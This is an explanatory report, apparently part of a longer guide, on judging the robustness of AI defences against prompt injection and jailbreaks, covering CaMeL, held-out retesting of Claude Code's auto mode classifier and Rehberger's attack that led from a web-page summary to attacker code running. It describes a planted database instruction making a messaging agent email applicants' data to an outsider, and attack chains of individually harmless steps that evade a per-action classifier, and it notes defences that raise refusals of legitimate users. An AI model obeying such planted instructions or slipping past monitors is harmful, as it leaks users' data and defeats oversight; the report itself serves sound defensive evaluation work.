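The guarantee can fail when several protected agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents that each used CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants, another sent messages, and the third coordinated them. The coordinator put the database's contents into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as trusted. An instruction planted in the database then made the messaging agent email the applicants' details to an outsider.

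On a larger set of static attacks, running CaMeL on each agent still cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. All the remaining successes came from this kind of handover. Peters-Gill and colleagues removed them by sending instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels, with the interpreter enforcing the separation. They ran these tests without any rules about data, so the results cover attacks that change the list of steps, not those that falsify summaries or alter addresses.

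In a test of 112 industrial maintenance and monitoring tasks, adding CaMeL to each agent lowered the completion rate by 21.6 points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. The planning model has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing that output, and stronger models seem to do this better. A request such as "do everything on my to-do list" is even harder, because the steps are in untrusted text.

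Sources disagree about how much CaMeL reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes it as maintaining "comparable task performance", while Ma and colleagues found that it was the most effective of their ten defences but reduced performance the most on four of five models. Ma and colleagues' newer measurements deserve more weight for anyone planning to install CaMeL, especially with a weaker model.

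Less strict limits can preserve more of a model's ordinary task performance. Progent, which restricts tool calls to those that fit the user's request, and ROPE, which checks where the details of an action came from, each lowered that performance by at most seven points in Ma and colleagues' main tests. Attack success stayed at or below 11% for every type of request. Some of the same researchers developed ROPE, so an outside test would be useful. DRIFT, which adds a language model that judges whether text conflicts with the user's task, lowered performance by as much as 25 points. Adaptive attacks also more than doubled the attack success rate against it, though to 9% at most.

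A report on a system with action limits should separate what is proved from what is measured. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) does this for a design in which ordinary software decides which actions to allow. A proof covers those decisions, provided the software labels each source correctly and nobody has tampered with it. The proof doesn't cover what the model writes, so it doesn't protect a user who acts on a false answer. Shkolnikov instead measured how well the written answers held up under attack. The system resisted 94% of held-out attacks, up from 27% without the defence, and 87% of adaptive attacks.

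### Retesting after a repair

Suppose a filter misses 12 attacks out of 100, and its developer adds those 12 texts to a blocklist. A retest on the same 100 attacks will find no misses, even though an attacker who changes a few words may get through again. The retest confirms that the developer installed the fix, but the tester needs attacks the developer never saw to find out whether the weakness is gone.

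Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, ran such a retest on Claude Code's auto mode classifier in 2026. It inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of the successful ones, along with recommendations. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo retested it on a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had never been given access to.

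The improved classifier caught about half of the held-out attacks that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Across the shared and held-out attacks combined, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The held-out result is more informative because the combined figure includes attacks that Anthropic had used to improve the classifier.

The new misses matter, even at a rate of 2%, because the classifier had been catching most attacks. If it originally missed 120 of 1,000 held-out attacks, catching half of those would leave 60. Missing 2% of the other 880 would add about 18, bringing the miss rate to 7.8%. The new misses would cancel about 30% of the gain, and a tester who reran only the old failures would not notice them.

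This is good evidence that the repair also worked on attacks Anthropic had not seen. But the same company wrote both sets of attacks, probably with similar methods, and had not developed the held-out set against the improved classifier. An attacker who looks for what the improved classifier misses could well get a rate above 7%.

Holding back attacks helps only if they differ enough from those used in the repair. If a tester has 1,000 variations on ten tricks and splits them in half at random, every trick will appear in both halves. It is better to hold back whole tricks, or all the work of some attackers. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, tested their probes on jailbreaks from people whose attempts they had never used in training. They then used the test set to choose each filter's weight in a combination, which could have made the combinations look slightly too good. This probably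 mattered little, because equal weights did almost as well for the best combination.

Once a developer has seen which attacks in a held-out set succeeded and has fixed the weaknesses they exposed, the set is no longer held out, and the next retest needs a new one.

After the held-out test, the tester should run a new adaptive attack on the complete repaired system, with the same budget as the attack that exposed the problem. If the system has several layers, the test attacker should be able to see when a filter blocks something if a real attacker could. The tester should then repeat the attack with one layer switched off at a time to see whether each layer contributes to the defense.

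The tester should also run the repaired system on the original plain requests and a fresh set of harmless tasks. Adding layers can make a model noticeably more likely to refuse legitimate users, as it did in Bayoumi and colleagues' study. For an agent, the harmless tasks should include some that come close to a new limit, such as paying a supplier whose bank details really have changed.

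## Judging reliability from a large or small drop

A large drop in a defended model's score under attack is easier to interpret than a small one. One successful attack is enough to reveal a weakness, but an attack can fail because the defence is good, because the attack is bad, or because of how the tester set up and graded the test.

### What a large drop proves

If the successes are genuine, a large drop proves that a working attack exists and that the baseline score did not predict how the model behaves under that attack. Later good results don't change this, because an attacker can still choose the attack that works, even if the model resists a hundred others.

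A large drop doesn't prove that attacks are common. An attack success rate covers only the cases in which somebody attacks, so the harm also depends on how often that happens:

Share of tasks that attacks spoil = share of tasks attacked × attack success rate

Suppose a small charity and a bank each have an assistant that reads a million emails. Ten of the charity's emails contain planted instructions, and these attacks succeed 95% of the time. At the bank, 10,000 emails contain them, and the attacks succeed 1% of the time. The charity suffers nine or ten successful attacks and the bank about 100, even though the bank's assistant is far better defended. The charity's advantage may not last, because attackers who learn that its assistant is an easy target may write to it more often.

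Anthropic's auto mode classifier still missed 7% of attacks when Apollo retested it. Anthropic warns against reading this as the miss rate on real traffic, because Apollo built the attacks to find the classifier's failures.

### A defence that loses 94 points

A large drop doesn't prove that the defence is useless either. That depends on how an undefended model does against the same attacks. Here are some invented attack success rates:

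| | Static attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended model | 60% | 98% |
| Defended model | 1% | 95% |

When the attacker adapts, the defended model's score falls by 94 points. The defence is almost useless against this attacker because it lowers the success rate by only 3 points, from 98% to 95%. If the test used 200 requests, even that difference could be chance. The same defence lowers the static attack's success rate by 59 points.

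The 94-point drop overstates how much protection was lost, because the undefended model also does 38 points worse against the adaptive attack. The defence's benefit falls by 56 points, from 59 to 3.

A filter that did nothing would leave the success rates at 60% for static attacks and 98% for adaptive ones, a gap of only 38 points. Ranking defences by the size of this gap would put the useless filter ahead of the defence in the table. For someone worried about adaptive attackers, the relevant comparison is between the adaptive success rates, 98% with the useless filter and 95% with the defence.

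How useful the defence is depends on who attacks. If 90% of attacks are static and 10% are adaptive, attacks succeed about 64% of the time without the defence and 10% with it, so the defence stops about five-sixths of the attacks that would have worked. If every attack is adaptive, it stops about 3% of them. Someone who uses a model to sort family emails mostly has to worry about static attacks, while a company whose model can move money should plan for adaptive ones. The mix can also change quickly, because once someone publishes an adaptive attack, everyone else can use it as a static one.

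### What a small drop may mean

A small drop may mean that the defence works. It may also come from weak attacks, a poor baseline, or a model that refuses nearly everything.

Readers can easily spot a poor baseline if the tester publishes the scores both with and without attacks. Goel and colleagues found their smallest drop for sexual content, where the grader had already marked about 41% of answers to the plain requests as unsafe, so the attacks had fewer safe answers left to change. A model that refuses every request scores high on both tests, and readers can detect this only from its false refusal rate.

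A grader that misses successful attacks can also make a drop look small. Timm and colleagues checked the grading program behind FAR.AI's leaderboard against 600 answers that people had labelled. It missed 23.6% of the successful attacks, and 33% of those in biology, but wrongly counted only 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes.

Missed answers matter because the leaderboard counts a jailbreak as universal only if it works on more than 75% of the 72 requests in an area, or at least 55. If a jailbreak worked on all 72 biology requests but the grader missed a third of the answers, the grader would record only 48 successes and the jailbreak would not count as universal. The absence of universal jailbreaks in biology is therefore weaker evidence than their absence in cyber, where the grader missed only 11.4%. The test can still detect strong jailbreaks in biology, since ten of the expert-chosen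 attacks counted as universal on an older model, Grok 4.3. The low rate of false alarms also makes the jailbreaks it did find more believable.

### The control test

The tester should first run the attack on an undefended model to check that the attack is strong enough. If it fails there, its failure against the defended model is no evidence that the defence works.

The control should use the same model, tools, requests, grader and number of attempts, with only the defence switched off. Suppose an attack succeeds on 4 of 100 requests without the defence and 1 of 100 with it. The 1% is weak evidence for the defence, because the attack rarely worked without it. If the attack had succeeded on 80 requests without the defence, the same 1% would be good evidence that the defence stops that attack. For an adaptive attack, the tester should run the whole search again on the undefended model, because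 attacks found for one system may not suit the other.

Timm and colleagues' leaderboard includes something close to a control. The same 1,500 attacks produced no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol but hundreds for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the attacks and the grader could clearly produce successes. Fable 5 and Sol also ran the opening stage with less reasoning, which generally makes a model easier to jailbreak, so the reasoning settings can't explain why they did better. Because the four models differ in much more than their defences, the comparison isn't a full control. It shows that Fable 5 and Sol resist these attacks, but not which of their protections is responsible.

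A defence trained into a model can't be switched off, but the developer can run the control on the version from before that training. Outsiders usually can't get that version and have to use an older or less protected model. Another option is to build a deliberately weakened copy and check that the attack exploits the weakness.

An attack can pass the control and still be too weak to test the defence. In the invented example, the static attack passed because it succeeded against the undefended model 60% of the time, but its 1% success rate against the defended model was a very poor guide to the adaptive result. The control rules out attacks that don't work at all, but an adaptive attack is needed to find out whether the attacker could get round the defence.

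### How much a pass should change the verdict

How far a pass should raise anyone's confidence depends on how many bad defences would also have passed. Let *r* be the probability, before the test, that a defence is robust, and let *f* be the share of fragile defences that pass. If robust defences always pass, Bayes' rule gives:

Probability that a defence is robust after a pass = *r* ÷ (*r* + (1 − *r*) × *f*)

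Imagine 100 new defences, of which 10 are robust and 90 are fragile. If all 10 robust defences and 80% of the fragile ones pass an easy test, 82 defences pass in total. Only 10 of those 82 are robust, so passing raises the probability that a defence is robust from 10% to about 12%. If all 10 robust defences but only 10% of the fragile ones pass a hard test, 19 pass in total. Ten of those 19 are robust, so passing the hard test raises the probability to about 53%.

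So the easy test was hardly worth running, and even passing the hard one leaves the probability that the defence is reliable close to 50%. Passing a second, equally hard test would raise it to about 92%, provided that a fragile defence that passed the first test was no more likely than other fragile defences to pass the second. Under the same condition, about ten easy tests would match one hard test. Ten collections of similar public jailbreaks are far from meeting that condition, because a defence that blocks one collection will probably block the rest.

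The 10% starting figure is a judgement, though a defensible one. Nasr and colleagues broke all twelve defences they tried. If those were a random sample, the true share of robust defences could still be as high as about 22%. The sample wasn't random, and it left out designs that fix an agent's plan before it reads any outside text. The starting figure for such a design should be higher for the attacks it is meant to stop. Most of the twelve had also done very well in their developers' own tests, so passing such a test should raise confidence very little.

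Real defences vary in how robust they are, and even a good one may occasionally fail a hard test. If robust defences passed the hard test only 70% of the time, a pass would raise the probability to 44% instead of 53%, and a failure would lower it to about 4% instead of zero.

### No successes in 720 attempts, then ten in 15

Two honest results on the same product can differ widely, as a case from August 2026 shows. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code on 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. None of the 720 attempts, ten per scenario, succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in auto mode. Successful attacks could have leaked private data, committed fraud or stolen login details.

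Anthropic published this result on August 7 and made auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans a week later. At a conference the month before, Anthropic's Cat Wu said the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack".

The security researcher Johann Rehberger, who writes as wunderwuzzi, wanted to see whether the zero would hold under a targeted attack. On August 26, in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026), he reported an attack that began when a user asked Claude Code to summarise a web page and ended with the attacker's code running on the user's computer. He tried three versions of the attack five times each, and they succeeded three, three and four times, according to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, an analysis of the case.

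| Test | Successes | Approximate 95% range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs, counting attempts | 0 of 720 | Up to 0.4% |
| Trajectory Labs, counting scenarios | 0 of 72 | Up to 4% |
| Rehberger, two of the versions | 3 of 5 each | 23% to 88% each |
| Rehberger, the other version | 4 of 5 | 36% to 97% |
| Rehberger, all versions together | 10 of 15 | 41% to 85% |

The 4% limit suits the commissioned test better because repeated attempts at one scenario are not independent. Even so, the lowest rate in Rehberger's ranges is more than five times that limit.

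Both results can be true. The 4% is an upper limit on the share of scenarios like the 72 in which an attack would work, while Rehberger's ranges describe how often his particular attack would work if he ran it again. If his attack had been a 73rd scenario, attackers would have broken one scenario in 73, or 1.4%, which is well below the limit. A test with no failures in 72 scenarios therefore doesn't rule out an attack that works most of the time.

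The attacks also differed in kind. Trajectory Labs had optimised its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, while Rehberger aimed his at Opus 5 in auto mode. In a post also called *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, the blogger Willison (2026) agreed with a reader that Rehberger's attack was not a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed a malicious instruction from the website. The danger came from the environment the model worked in. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* adds that each of the agent's actions looked reasonable on its own, so a classifier that judges one action at a time had little basis for blocking them. A larger set of ordinary prompt injections might never have included an attack like this.

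The commissioned test is also a poor control test of auto mode, because its attacks hardly ever worked on the Claude models even without auto mode. If each of the three models faced all 720 attempts, only about two in 2,160 succeeded. The zero is therefore decent evidence that these models resist attacks of this type, but almost no evidence about what auto mode adds.

Rehberger's runs have limits too. He calls the sample small, and The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* quotes him describing the results as "representative for a motivated attack, but not comprehensive". The 60% to 80% success rate is for a finished attack and doesn't account for the work of developing it. The runs used auto mode, so they don't show how often the attack would have worked without it. Auto mode made matters worse in a few runs, where Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it but the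 classifier blocked the command.

#### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic closed Rehberger's report as "Informative", meaning that it did not treat the attack as a vulnerability to fix. In his paraphrase, the company called auto mode "a convenience feature backed by a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee". It said the classifier can't be expected to catch determined attacks made of individually harmless steps, and that users who want real protection should isolate the agent from the rest of the computer and restrict its network access. The Next Web reports that Anthropic did not respond to The Register's request for comment.

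The reply is consistent with Anthropic's August announcement, which says that auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. But the announcement gave far more prominence to the absence of successful attacks, and Rehberger finds the two messages hard to reconcile. He has a point, because many readers will have taken an accurate report of zero successful attacks in one test to mean that attacks on the product don't succeed in general.

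A safeguard that fails against deliberate attacks can still prevent many accidents, so these failures don't mean that users should switch auto mode off and approve each action themselves. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged. It found a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The comparison is rough because users chose their own mode and a model graded the sessions, and it mostly concerns ordinary mistakes rather than attacks.

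In early September Anthropic reduced what auto mode approves without asking. It doesn't claim in the release notes that the changes would have stopped Rehberger's attack, so anyone relying on the changes would need to test whether they stop it.

### Competing standards

The disagreement over auto mode is partly about what counts as a working defence. Nasr and colleagues have the strictest standard. They don't consider a defence robust if it fails against any adaptive attack of the kinds they describe. A test can never prove that a defence is secure, so the tester should try as hard as possible to break it and report being unable to.

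This rule suits a research paper that claims a new defence is robust, or a system in which one successful attack would be intolerable, such as an agent that can empty a company's bank account. It's less useful for choosing between imperfect defences. Cunningham and colleagues' filters had one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts, while a protective prompt may be broken within minutes, yet both fail under a strict reading of the rule. Nasr and colleagues see some value in defences that fail, and recommend filters as a limited protection against unsophisticated attackers.

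In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI puts more weight on the attacker's costs and measures robustness by the price of finding a universal jailbreak, on the grounds that every leading model can be broken at some price. This is a better guide for a government or company comparing models, because it distinguishes a defence that stops casual misuse from one that is expensive to defeat.

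Making a model expensive to attack protects people only if the attacker has no cheaper way to get the same result. FAR.AI points out that someone refused by one model will probably try others. If an attacker can get the same dangerous help from a rival model for $58, raising the cost of attacking the first model to $14,000 may only send them to the rival. This reasoning applies much less to prompt injection, where the attacker has to beat whichever model the victim uses.

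Making an attack more expensive to develop also protects less if the attacker can reuse it. Suppose a planted instruction earns a thief $200 when it works, and it works half the time, so each target is worth $100 on average. If the attack costs $300 to develop, the thief breaks even after three targets. If it costs $14,000, the thief needs 140, which is a real obstacle if the victims are a few small firms but not if the thief can email thousands of people. Terrorists aren't after profit, so the cost matters mainly because some of them lack the money or patience to develop the attack.

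MLCommons treats the drop as a tool for improving models. Goel and colleagues say that their grades are not an assessment of risk. Because an attacker needs only one success, they accept that the risk could be seen as nearly the same however many unsafe answers a model gives, a view close to that of Nasr and colleagues. Goel and colleagues suggest that a developer set a maximum drop for each type of harm before release, investigate when a model exceeds it, and test again after each change.

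Limiting the drop works well for a team comparing successive versions of its own model, as long as the drop isn't the only target. With a limit of 10 points, a model that falls from 97% to 85% would fail, while one that falls from 60% to 52% would pass. Requiring a post-attack score above 52% would exclude the second model. Nasr and colleagues warn developers against treating a particular set of attacks as the target, because a model can learn to resist that set without becoming harder to attack in other ways. A team can keep a fixed set to notice when an update breaks something, but it needs to test new attacks before claiming that the model is more secure.

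The three groups disagree about whether a defence that merely slows attackers should be called robust. For most decisions, the label matters less than who is likely to attack and how much harm one successful attack would do. A school can accept a defence for a homework tutor that a determined pupil might beat after a weekend's work, but a hospital shouldn't accept the same defence for an agent that can change prescriptions.

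### A checklist for reading a published score

1. Look for the baseline score, the post-attack score and an undefended model's result under the same attack. Without the last of these, nobody can tell how much the defence contributed.

2. Find out which model the attacks were developed on. If it wasn't the system under test, the result measures resistance to transferred attacks.

3. If there were no successes or very few, count the different scenarios, not the attempts, and divide three by that number for a rough upper limit when there were none. Then ask what kinds of attack the scenarios left out.

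4. Check how many tries the attacker had, and whether the success rate was still rising when the test stopped.

5. For a large drop, see whether people read the successful attacks. For a small one, see whether they read a sample of the failures, where a grader's misses would be.

6. Check what happened to harmless requests and ordinary tasks.

7. Compare the claim with the test. "No attack succeeded in 72 scenarios" is a finding, while "secure against prompt injection" is a prediction about attackers who have not tried yet.

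8. Search for later attacks on the same product. Rehberger published his 19 days after Anthropic announced the zero.
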